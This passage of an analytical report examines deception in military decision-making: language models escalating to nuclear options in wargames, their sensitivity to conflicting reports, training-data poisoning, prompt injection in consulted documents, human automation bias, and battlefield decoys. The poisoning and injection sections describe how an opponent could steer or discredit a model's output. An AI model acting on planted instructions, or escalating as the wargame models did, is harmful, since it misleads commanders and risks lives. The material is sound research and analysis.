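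Even the lowest of these rates could matter in a long crisis. If a model chose a nuclear option 8% of the time and each decision were independent, it would do so at least once in 74% of crises lasting 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games. An opponent may therefore only need to keep provoking a model until it escalates. Predicting which provocation will work is harder, because the language models' responses were far less dependable than KataGo's weakness. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions.

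Human players are sometimes more aggressive than models. *Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024) describes a Taiwan crisis game in which a human team playing the US National Security Council kept escalating, while an AI in the same role played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

### False intelligence in the model's input

In all these studies, the models act on information that nobody has tampered with. Experiments that plant false material are much rarer, and apparently no public one has measured whether planted intelligence makes a model escalate.

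*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how language models respond to an opponent's false data. It gave nine models 136 battlefield problems based on real conflicts since 1945 and scored their plans from 0 to 1 for choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. It then removed part of the information or replaced it with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with full information, 0.74 with 40% of it missing and 0.48 with 40% replaced by conflicting reports. Models tended to follow one version of events and ignore the contradiction.

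Conflicting reports reduced the model's performance more than three times as much as missing ones did, which suggests that an opponent would gain more from deceiving such a system than from jamming its sources. The test probably understates what a clever deceiver could do, because nobody designed the false reports to produce a particular decision. However, the researchers did not give the same reports to human staff, who might also have done badly. The three language models that scored the plans were also among the nine being tested.

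An opponent could instead put falsehoods into the training data. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) reports on eight models trained on false facts. When asked directly, they gave the false answer at least 96% of the time. But in a game where the same facts mattered, they made the choice that matched the false facts only 3–21% of the time, 2–14 percentage points more often than models trained on the truth. Question-and-answer tests may therefore exaggerate how much poisoning changes decisions. A defender who knew which questions to ask could also use such tests to detect this kind of poisoning easily.

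Hostile instructions hidden in a document can backfire. In *The Injection Paradox* (2026), researchers planted such instructions in documents that models consulted before recommending brands. The same instructions made GPT models favour the attacker's brand and Claude models avoid it. An opponent who didn't know which model a headquarters used could therefore discredit their own false report. One who did know might add a crude hidden instruction to a true report so that the model would disregard it. Nobody seems to have tried this with military intelligence. Even in finance, where language models already trade in experiments, *AutoRedTrader* (2026) describes the path from false text to a final decision as poorly understood.

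### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which people played the states. It was set in a future where China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all four had autonomous forces. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used these settings to signal resolve.

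The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, recounts the game's moves. Japan and the United States held an exercise with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic, and China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths. China then fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew. The game ended there, and the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

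Each step was stronger than the one before, as in the feedback model when the multiplier is above one. Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people neither expected nor could manage, and the study lists the speed of autonomous systems as a cause of unintended escalation. But the moves are at least as much evidence of other causes. The Americans could not tell what the blockade was for, and both sides found it easy to attack uncrewed machines. Nobody staged a false signal, and China passed up the chance to provoke the automatic missile defences.

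The study concluded that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines took the physical risks, as they mostly did in the American and Japanese forces. The disadvantage was that this arrangement left China to decide when to escalate.

### From games to real command

RAND's result came from a single game about forces that did not yet exist, so the machines' behaviour reflected what the designers and players expected of them. War on the Rocks notes that wargames typically have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that players, who do not have to live with the results, are more inclined to act than real leaders are. Language models can play hundreds of times, which helps with the small number of runs but not with the other problems. They also lack the professional experience that makes human players' choices worth studying.

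Results from language models also depend heavily on the test's setup. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of Jensen and colleagues' eight models choose nuclear options more often. A figure such as Payne's 86% therefore describes how a model behaves in a particular game, with its own instructions and a menu of actions that the designer wrote. A real headquarters would also put people between the model's advice and any attack. They might catch an error, though one almost got through in the case of the Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded.

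Models also change quickly. Payne's paper on GPT-5.2 appeared in February 2026, and by March Li and colleagues had published results for GPT-5.4. Some habits may outlast a particular version, since Payne saw similarities with how earlier models from the same companies had played a simpler game. KataGo's weakness outlasted its updates. The updated versions nearly always beat the attacks they had trained against, and would have passed any test that used only those attacks, but the weakness reappeared when researchers let the attacker train again.

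## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Many of the systems described so far leave the final decision to a person. To be useful, that person must reject the software's output when it is wrong, including when false data has corrupted it, and accept it when it is right. Automation bias makes people accept output they should reject. The opposite error, called algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did in 1988.

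Automation bias can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to ignore a real threat because the machine raised no alarm. Experiments mostly study the first error. A participant makes a judgement, receives advice that the experimenters have made right or wrong at random, and may then revise the judgement. If the participant changes a correct judgement to a wrong one, the advice probably caused the change.

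To interpret the result, we need to know how accurate participants are without advice, because someone who is only guessing loses nothing by following advice that is right half the time. It also helps to give some participants the same advice from a human, since people defer to colleagues too.

### Nine countries and ten aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment of this kind on a military task, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which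 the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

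These rates count good and bad advice together, so a lower rate is not necessarily better. Switches that either corrected a mistake or introduced one are more informative. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of these switches that were corrections rose from about 50%, where the advice did as much harm as good, to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. There is also little data at the top of the scale, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

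A larger problem with applying the experiment to military crews is that participants did little better than chance during practice, even with no time limit. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, and guessing would have given them 2.5. Most people that unsure would sensibly take advice from anyone. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for the people who would do this work, but their next study gave reason to doubt it.

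### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could confirm the right answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

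Both percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each, and about four-ninths of rounds came with AI advice, right or wrong. That gives 1,560 rounds, close to the paper's total of 1,592. When the researchers considered only rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the predicted rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The ratio between the two groups is about the same as before, but automation bias looks twice as common in both.

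Cadets and the public rejected correct advice at almost the same rate (44% and 45%). Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them better at accepting good advice. This conclusion is shaky because they counted people as following advice only if they switched answers. A cadet who was already right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed may have counted as rejecting the advice. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their own first answers.

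The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but it is based on only 20 errors. Cadets also changed their answers about half as often as the public after advice from a human analyst, so they may simply stick to their own judgement more. They had reason to, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%.

### Simulated decisions to kill

People deferred to the machine much more often in an experiment where they could not check the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight aerial photographs in succession, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They then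 heard a robot's opinion, decided again, and either fired a missile or withdrew. The robot's opinion was random, but it told participants that it could analyse such images, while admitting that it could make mistakes.

The first experiment used 135 university students in a laboratory, and the second used 423 American adults online.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
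| Reversed it when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Final judgement correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The reversal rates cover all first judgements, including wrong ones that people were right to abandon. For the students, the rate for correct judgements can be estimated by assuming that their first answers were as accurate before disagreements as in the experiment as a whole. Out of 100 disagreements, 72.1 first answers and 53.8 final answers would then be correct, a net loss of 18.3. Since there were 58.3 reversals, about 38 must have changed a correct answer to a wrong one and 20 must have corrected a wrong one. On this estimate, students abandoned roughly 53% of their correct judgements and 72% of their wrong ones.

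For the online adults, the same calculation implies that they reversed 70% of their correct judgements and 62% of their wrong ones. That contradicts Holbrook and colleagues' finding that people in both experiments were less likely to reverse correct judgements, so the assumption about accuracy is probably wrong for this group. The loss of nearly 24 percentage points in accuracy does not depend on that assumption.

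A similar estimate for the aircraft task suggests that wrong AI advice made the public abandon about 35% of their correct answers and the cadets about 11%, if their first answers were as accurate as those in the practice round. The students in the drone task did worse than either group, perhaps because the symbol had vanished and they could not check it, whereas participants in the aircraft task could still compare the aircraft with a guide. This is only a plausible explanation, because the tasks, people and advice all differed.

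The drone operators gave way mainly when they were unsure. On a scale of 0 to 100, students who later reversed their answers had rated their initial confidence at 49 on average, compared with 66 for those who held firm. The online adults rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, although nobody told them how either was doing. Switching would have been sensible if they had been right about the robot, but their mistake was to believe in it without any evidence of its skill. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that the robot's frequent disagreement could have made people suspicious, but even a perfect robot would disagree half the time with somebody who was guessing.

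The robot's appearance made little difference. Students followed a life-sized robot and a projected one equally, and the online adults reversed 68% of judgements for a talking humanoid and 65% for a plain machine that displayed its opinion as text. No experiment included a human adviser, so the results cannot show whether people trusted the robot because it was a machine.

### What soldiers say about trusting AI

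Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI that helps with strategic decisions. The study used a conjoint survey, which shows people hypothetical systems with randomly mixed features and measures how each feature changes their answers. A Lushenko survey described in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* collected nearly 100 responses. Each officer rated nine scenarios, giving more than 800 ratings. The article describes this as strong statistical power, but nine ratings from one officer are less informative than one rating from each of nine officers, and Lushenko cautions that the sample does not represent the US military.

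Kahn and colleagues summarise Lushenko's research as finding that the military personnel surveyed trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how to use and supervise it. Such surveys can show which features make officers more willing to accept a system, but they do not test whether those officers would notice a false target. West Point cadets scored slightly higher than the public on a general measure of trust in AI, yet followed wrong advice from AI less than half as often.

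People may also trust a machine with some tasks but not others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical military decisions, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Those with the robot often objected that it could not understand morality. One wrote that it was "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". Someone who relied on a robot for intelligence but made the moral judgement themselves would still be exposed to an opponent who corrupted the intelligence.

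### NATO planners and a fabricated video

In late 2025, experienced NATO planners took part in a trial that included a falsehood from a simulated opponent. Rauschenbach, who runs public-sector business at Reality Defender, describes the trial in *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*. The company sells software for detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings made with AI, and it made the false material for the trial. The trial was part of NATO's Innovation Continuum, a year-long programme of experiments and demonstrations. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) describes the programme's final week in Istanbul, where NATO bodies, companies and universities demonstrated new technology.

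The planners worked on a crisis in a fictional region. They received detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat, and a fabricated news video that indicated otherwise. According to Rauschenbach, they repeatedly ignored the reports in favour of the video and ordered military action because of it.

This would be an important result, since it runs from a planted falsehood to a harmful order by professionals. But the company's account leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge it:

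- how many planners took part, and whether they decided separately or as a group
- how many of them favoured action, and what action they ordered
- how much time they had
- whether they knew that the reports were verified, or could ask for the video to be checked
- what a comparable group did without the video.

The last omission matters most, because some planners might have ordered action anyway. The number of groups matters too. If only one group took part, it could have acted even if just 5% of such groups would. Rauschenbach also blames time pressure, but mentions no group that had longer to decide. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* repeats the company's account without adding data. The result may be true, but the evidence is weak because it is a single account, without figures, from a company with a commercial interest in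 alarming results.

Even if the account is complete, the trial is a poor example of automation bias, because the planners erred by believing a video over accurate information that included the output of trusted analytical tools. More trust in technical reporting would have helped them. The trial shows how vivid false evidence might lead people to disregard a good system's accurate output, which an opponent could attempt without tampering with the system.

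### Errors that an opponent would choose

In the NATO trial, someone chose the false information in order to mislead, whereas in the other experiments the machine was wrong at random times.

| Experiment | People | Source of the error | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft task (Horowitz and Kahn) | About 9,000 adults | Random | Human adviser, no advice |
| Aircraft task (Kahn and colleagues) | 236 cadets | Random | Human adviser, no advice, 702 civilians |
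| Drone task (Holbrook and colleagues) | 135 students and 423 adults | Random | Different robots, no human adviser |
| NATO trial (Rauschenbach) | Planners, number not given | Chosen to mislead | None described |

Experiments that use random errors probably understate how far a competent opponent could mislead the same people. An opponent would try to plant the error where the operator was least sure, and in the drone task unsure people were the most likely to give way to the machine. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, people make more automation-bias errors when a machine has been constantly accurate than when its accuracy has varied. An opponent may therefore do best to wait until a system has worked well for months before using it to pass on a single piece of false information.

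Operators could also learn a corrupted system's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports that people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the help ended. In one of the experiments, the errors didn't decline at all when people began working alone, and the bias spread to ambiguous cases. If the same is true of military analysts, they would need retraining even after a poisoned model was repaired. A system that nobody had tampered with could do the same damage, but only if its errors followed a consistent pattern that people could learn.

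In the drone experiments, participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that a target was civilian than a judgement that it was an enemy. An opponent might therefore find it easier to make an operator spare a real enemy than kill civilians. But the participants were students and online volunteers, and the researchers had just shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and the aftermath of a drone strike. A crew expecting a missile attack might be more reluctant to reverse a judgement that a target was an enemy.

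The experiments could also exaggerate the danger. Participants worked alone, had no second sensor and could not telephone anyone. In the drone task they had no way of learning that the robot was useless, while a real crew would sometimes find out that a target had been false. The experimenters also controlled what each person saw, whereas an opponent first has to get false information through the software, and the laboratory attacks on target recognition showed that this can be difficult.

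### Training, confidence scores and judging first

Training is the most popular remedy, and the West Point study is the best evidence for it here. But nobody assigned cadets to training at random, and the academy selects its students. The two surveys also took place in different years, 2022 and 2025. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, while the public respondents came from nine countries. Any of these differences could have affected how carefully people did the task.

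The results also do not show that AI education helps people resist wrong advice. Cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for whether a person was a cadet or a member of the public. General military training, selection or motivation could explain the cadets' advantage equally well. A proper test would take people from one military course, train half of them in how the system fails, and then show everyone the same false outputs.

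These experiments did not test confidence scores, which are meant to tell people when to rely on a machine. The closest they came was describing how well the adviser had been tested. In the nine-country survey, hearing that an adviser had undergone extensive testing made people slightly more likely to follow it, by less than two percentage points for AI advice. Cadets responded more strongly, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not, counting human and AI advisers together.

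Kahn and colleagues see this as good judgement, and in ordinary use it would be. However, the researchers had randomised both the description and the correctness of the advice, so the description could not indicate whether a particular piece of advice was correct. A real system that passed every test could likewise give false outputs once an opponent fed it false data, and its good record would make the deception more persuasive. A confidence score for each output would protect people only if it fell during an attack, and KataGo's fell too late to be a warning.

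Explanations might help by giving people something to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Neither the aircraft task nor the drone task tested an explanation, and both used scripted advice, so they provide little evidence about language models, which can produce a fluent reason for almost any conclusion.

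The third remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Everyone in both tasks already did this. The students still gave way in 58% of disagreements and the online adults in 67%, so judging first is not enough. We cannot tell whether it reduces the problem, because no group in either study saw the advice first.

Holbrook and colleagues propose stronger versions, such as requiring a pause for thought before the advice appears or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which measures that forced people to think more analytically reduced overtrust. In military systems, such a pause would delay decisions by seconds. It would also do little against an opponent's falsehoods unless the operator could consult a separate source.

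### Time pressure and organisational culture

These experiments give limited support to the claim about speed. In the aircraft task, participants switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. But those rounds could combine a shorter time limit with a more obscured aircraft, so the effect of haste alone is unknown. In the drone task, participants could take as long as they liked over their first judgement and still deferred to a random robot, so overtrust can occur without haste. Extra time might matter more for people who could use it to gather evidence, which the drone task's participants could not do once the symbol had disappeared.

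Culture is even harder to study with experiments. The West Point comparison is evidence against the idea that military people defer to machines simply because they are military. Kahn and colleagues had considered beforehand that pressure to decide quickly could encourage officers to delegate to software, but they found the opposite among cadets. However, most cadets have not yet spent years with a particular system or served under a commander who expects them to trust it. A Patriot crew trained to react quickly could behave differently from the same people in a classroom.

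Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures required personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justified, the resulting errors would come from the organisation and not from an operator's automation bias. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. Researchers could randomly assign some teams a commander who rewards fast agreement with the system and others a commander who rewards checking, then show both groups the same planted false information. They would also need to include correct alarms, since a team that rejected every alarm would appear resistant to deception but would also dismiss warnings of real missiles.

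## Battlefield evidence on decoys and lures

In war, crews react to false targets with their own lives at risk, which laboratory experiments and wargames cannot reproduce. Most of the evidence comes from air defence, because a radar reveals its position whenever it transmits.

A radar finds an aircraft by sending out radio pulses and detecting their echoes. A pulse weakens on the way out, and its echo weakens again on the way back. At twice the distance, the echo is sixteen times weaker, but the pulse that reaches the aircraft is only four times weaker. An aircraft with a suitable receiver can therefore usually detect the radar before the radar detects the aircraft. Receivers in two places can locate the radar, and an anti-radiation missile can follow the pulses back to the antenna.

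A careful air-defense crew keeps its radar off until there is something worth tracking, so an attacker sends a lure to make the crew transmit or fire. Suppose a battery has 12 missiles ready and fires two at each target. Six decoys would empty its launchers even if every missile hit, and real aircraft could attack while the crew reloaded. A crew that keeps its radar off avoids this but can't guide radar-controlled missiles.

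### The Bekaa Valley, 1982

In 1981 Syria began moving Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Israel destroyed most of them on 9 June 1982, three days after invading Lebanon. *The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988), a staff-college student paper by a US Air Force major, reconstructs the attack from open sources.

The Syrians had made the attack easier to plan. Many of their mobile batteries had stayed dug in for over a year, and their crews often switched on radars for practice. Israeli drones recorded the batteries' positions and radar frequencies. Israel also rehearsed near the border for 13 months. According to Clary, Palestinian and Syrian forces reacted to the first five exercises and then stopped reacting, and the ninth turned out to be the invasion. This pattern closely matches what Soviet theory called "pacification".

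David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli air force, writes in *The Air Arm during the Lebanon War 1982* that the attack began at 14:00 and that within five minutes Syria had ordered all its aircraft to land. Its missile crews could then shoot at anything in the air without first identifying it. Under the threshold formula, the order made it rational to fire on weaker evidence because it removed the main harm from a false alarm, the loss of a Syrian pilot.

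Clary divides the attack into three phases:

1. Slow reconnaissance drones checked the positions of the batteries. Decoy drones called Samson and Delilah followed, with a speed and radar appearance closer to those of attacking aircraft. They came out of the afternoon sun, which hampered optical aiming and made the crews rely on radar. The Syrians fired most of their available missiles at them.
2. Receivers on an Israeli Boeing 707 confirmed that the radars were on and the batteries were reloading. Israel then jammed the radars, shelled the sites and launched anti-radiation missiles.
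3. Aircraft bombed the surviving radar vans and launchers. Some Syrian crews kept firing without radar guidance, and others switched off their remaining radars.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002), which draws on an interview with Ivry, also reports that drones went in first to make the radars switch on. The accounts agree that Israel lost no aircraft in the attack, which it codenamed Mole Cricket 19, but their other figures differ. The table includes totals from the Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* and the CIA briefing *Israel-Lebanon* (1983).

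| Source | Missile batteries | Syrian aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Clary | 17 of 19 destroyed in ten minutes | 23 in the first air battle, 85 in all |
| Ivry | 13 destroyed, 6 paralysed | 26 in 40 minutes |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | All 19 destroyed within two hours | 82 by the ceasefire |
| Jerusalem Post | 15 of 19 destroyed within two hours | 90 |
| CIA | No figure | 83 fighters |

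Part of the disagreement is about what counts as destroyed. Ivry required two separate confirmations that a battery was destroyed. Thirteen had both, and the other six had one and were no longer transmitting. The aircraft totals also cover different periods.

The decoys clearly drew fire, but nobody can say how much they contributed to the victory. Ivry gives more weight to jamming and to chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar. Israel used twice as much of each as its analysts had calculated it needed, and left the Syrian defences almost blind.

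The Syrian reaction seems to have come mostly from human decisions. Commanders chose to land the fighters, and Clary blames the missile crews for poor target discrimination and firing discipline. After the defeat, the Soviet Union supplied an automated command system for Syria's air-defence network, according to the CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984). This suggests that the 1982 network had depended more on people.

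This case also offers some support for the claim about trust. Ivry, the winning commander, thought the Syrians landed their fighters because they had great confidence in their missiles, which had done well against Israel in 1973. If he was right, faith in a weapon led commanders to drop a safeguard, but this is only his interpretation of what the Syrians were thinking.

### Iraq, 1991

The United States used a similar lure on the first night of its air war against Iraq. Under a secret project called Scathe Mean, the Air Force converted drones normally used as practice targets into decoys. It acquired 44, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Northrop BQM-74C*, and flew 40 to Saudi Arabia, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Scathe Mean in Desert Storm* (2015).

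The most detailed figures come from dstorm.eu, a hobbyist website, and may be inaccurate. Crews launched 37 drones ahead of the second wave of attacks, mostly in groups of three. Iraqi aircraft intercepted one group. The others flew more than 500 kilometres at about 630 kilometres an hour, and those sent to Baghdad circled for up to 20 minutes. Iraqi radars searched for the drones, and coalition strike aircraft then attacked the radars. According to HistoryNet, US Navy pilots also released smaller air-launched decoys that night.

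The Iraqis soon began firing missiles without switching on their radars when allied aircraft were nearby, according to a report in *Aviation Week* quoted by Arms Control Wonk. An official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Electronic Storm* said that in many cases they "just shot the missiles in the air", and thought that their few hits were probably flukes. The crews had learned to avoid the lure, but without radar their missiles lost most of their accuracy.

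The museum says the decoys "significantly reduced" coalition aircraft losses but does not estimate how many aircraft they saved. Such an estimate would be hard to make because the decoys worked alongside jamming, anti-radiation missiles and precision-guided bombs, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and stealth aircraft had already hit Baghdad.

Iraq's defences were more automated than Syria's appear to have been in 1982. The Pentagon's report on the war, quoted by From Balloons to Drones, a website on the history of air power, calls the network around Baghdad "computer-controlled" and denser than those around most Eastern European cities in the Cold War. The site's article *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM*, however, argues that Iraq's 58 missile batteries could give its strategic targets only thin cover. Neither description establishes whether computers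 or officers decided to turn on the radars when the drones appeared. The later switch to unguided fire looks like a human decision, since it abandoned the procedure that the equipment was built for.

The lure might also have misled Moscow, which was not its target. The Air Force gave the drones to a unit that had trained crews for nuclear-armed cruise missiles, because those crews had the right skills and a treaty was abolishing their weapons. The drones somewhat resembled the missiles, and the unit launched them from the ground using trucks. In the Arms Control Wonk article, Jeffrey Lewis says he thinks that if Moscow had discovered the deployment, it would have concluded that the United States was secretly placing nuclear missiles in Saudi Arabia. This did not happen, but the example shows how a deception aimed at one opponent could alarm another.

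### How a modern decoy imitates an aircraft

The American Miniature Air-Launched Decoy (MALD) is a jet-powered craft launched from another aircraft. It is much smaller than a fighter, so its natural radar echo would not look like a fighter's. According to BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets*, the decoy receives the enemy's radar pulses and sends back altered copies that imitate features of a real fighter's echo.

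A large aircraft reflects a radar pulse from its nose slightly before its tail, so the MALD decoy spreads its reply over time to appear longer. It also adds the flutter that spinning engine blades give an echo, and it varies the strength of its reply to copy how a real echo changes when an aircraft turns and different surfaces reflect the pulse. A radar that checks any of these features to reject simple decoys may therefore still mistake MALD for an aircraft. A camera or heat sensor might not, which is the advantage of using sensors with different weaknesses.

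The wars in Ukraine and Iran have led Raytheon to resume production of its MALD decoy, according to BGR, although the article describes no use of MALD in either war. Photographs from May 2023 appear to show MALD wreckage in the Luhansk region of eastern Ukraine. Wreckage is good evidence that Ukraine launched the decoy, but it doesn't show whether a Russian radar tracked the decoy as an aircraft or whether anybody fired at it.

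### Gerbera and Parodiya

Russia's decoys in Ukraine are much simpler and far more numerous. Gerbera, made of foam, and Parodiya, made of wood, both imitate the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia also builds under the name Geran. They carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar pulses strongly back towards their source, giving a small drone a Shahed-sized echo. Russia has used Parodiya since at least autumn 2024 and used it again in May 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses Parodiya decoy drones again during attack on Kyiv Oblast* (2026).

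Reports often put decoys at either 50% or 40% of Russian drone launches. Both figures come from Yurii Ihnat, the spokesman for Ukraine's air force. He gave the split as 50–50 in February 2025 (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*) and as roughly 60% Shaheds to 40% decoys in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*.

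The lower figure fits the end of 2025 better. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* puts hits at 17.27% of all launches and 28.21% of strike-drone launches. If both percentages count the same hits, strike drones made up 17.27/28.21, or about 61%, of launches, and decoys made up the other 39%. This may not be independent confirmation, because the Institute's sources include official Ukrainian statements.

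The share also changes from night to night. Some Gerberas carry explosives, so one analyst might count them as decoys and another as attack drones. The 50% and 40% figures are therefore best read as rough averages for different periods.

Ukraine's published totals for late 2026 give only an upper limit on the share of decoys. Russia launched just over 1,900 drones between 22 and 28 November, of which 1,126 were jet-powered Shaheds, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The remaining 41% included both propeller-driven Shaheds and decoys, so decoys must have made up less than 41% of the total, and the older 50% figure cannot be right for that week.

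### The cost of shooting at everything

Decoys and Shaheds were very hard to tell apart in flight, at least at first. In late 2024 Ihnat said that each drone was "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude, according to ABC News' *Operation False Target*. Ukraine therefore tried to stop all of them, because a single armed drone could kill. This drained its resources even though the people in charge knew that most of the drones were decoys.

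This mattered because Russia's decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western anti-aircraft missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars (Maurin, 2026, *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*). Ukraine responded with interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs about $2,500.

In May 2026 interceptor drones destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types, according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*, an account of an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Texty. There appears to be no public count of how many were decoys, or of the interceptors Ukraine used on them. If 40% were decoys and each took one interceptor, Ukraine would have used about 1,400 interceptors on decoys that month.

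| | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|
| 1,400 decoys at $10,000 each | $14 million |
| 1,400 Sting interceptors at $2,500 each | $3.5 million |
| 1,400 missiles at $500,000 each | $700 million |

At these prices, Ukraine could use up to four Stings per decoy without spending more than Russia. This comparison leaves out the cost of crews, radars and launch sites. Decoys can still help Russia if interceptors run short, as the earlier saturation calculation showed.

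There is less evidence for better classification. Ukrainian analysts can study wreckage, and Maurin expects a system trained on confirmed decoys to recognise their signatures. This is reasonable, but Maurin has not shown that it happens in combat. Cheap interceptors also make classification less important, because a defender who can afford to shoot at everything has less need to tell a decoy from a Shahed.

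Russia has also made classification less useful. Some Gerberas carry up to five kilograms of explosive, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia equips decoy Gerbera drones with explosive payloads*. Ukrainian military intelligence says in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* that the new Gerbera-2 carries 25 kilograms and has a rear-facing camera to spot approaching interceptors. A defender who correctly identifies a Gerbera may still have to shoot it down. Even an unarmed Gerbera can gather electronic intelligence on the positions of air defences, RBC-Ukraine reports, so it can do the same job as the drones over the Bekaa Valley.

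Russia's bigger change in 2026 was towards faster drones, as it evidently no longer thought that large numbers of cheap ones were enough. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, attributes the change to Ukraine shooting down 92–96% of propeller-driven Shaheds during attacks deep behind the lines (Sereda, *Ukrainian forces are shooting down 92–96 per cent of conventional 'Shahed' drones*). Launches of jet-powered drones rose from about 350 in June to more than 4,000 in October. In the last full week of November, Ukraine stopped 77% of them, compared with 91% of the slower Shaheds and decoys.

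Ukraine also uses decoy drones. Ukrainian sources in Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them* say the decoys draw Russian fire so that armed drones can fly past while the Russians reload, and make Russia waste single-use interceptors.

### A false radio call at Kotlyne

Lures can also work on soldiers with no automated system involved. Édouard Maurin was in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk on the night of 5 January 2025. Ukrainian troops were due to occupy a trench at Kotlyne the next day, but their commanders did not know which side held it. Because they knew the Russians were listening to their radio, Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called the command centre for help.

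Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two people coming out of a bunker with a third, unarmed person and starting to check the trench. Maurin concluded that the Russians had intercepted the call and sent the two soldiers holding the position, apparently with a prisoner, to investigate. The reaction gave the Ukrainians the information they wanted.

The timing makes this explanation likely, although a routine patrol at that moment would have looked the same. It is also one person's account. Maurin has since founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in persuading armies of their value. But Maurin stresses in the article that the reaction was human, and calls the effect of such deception on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

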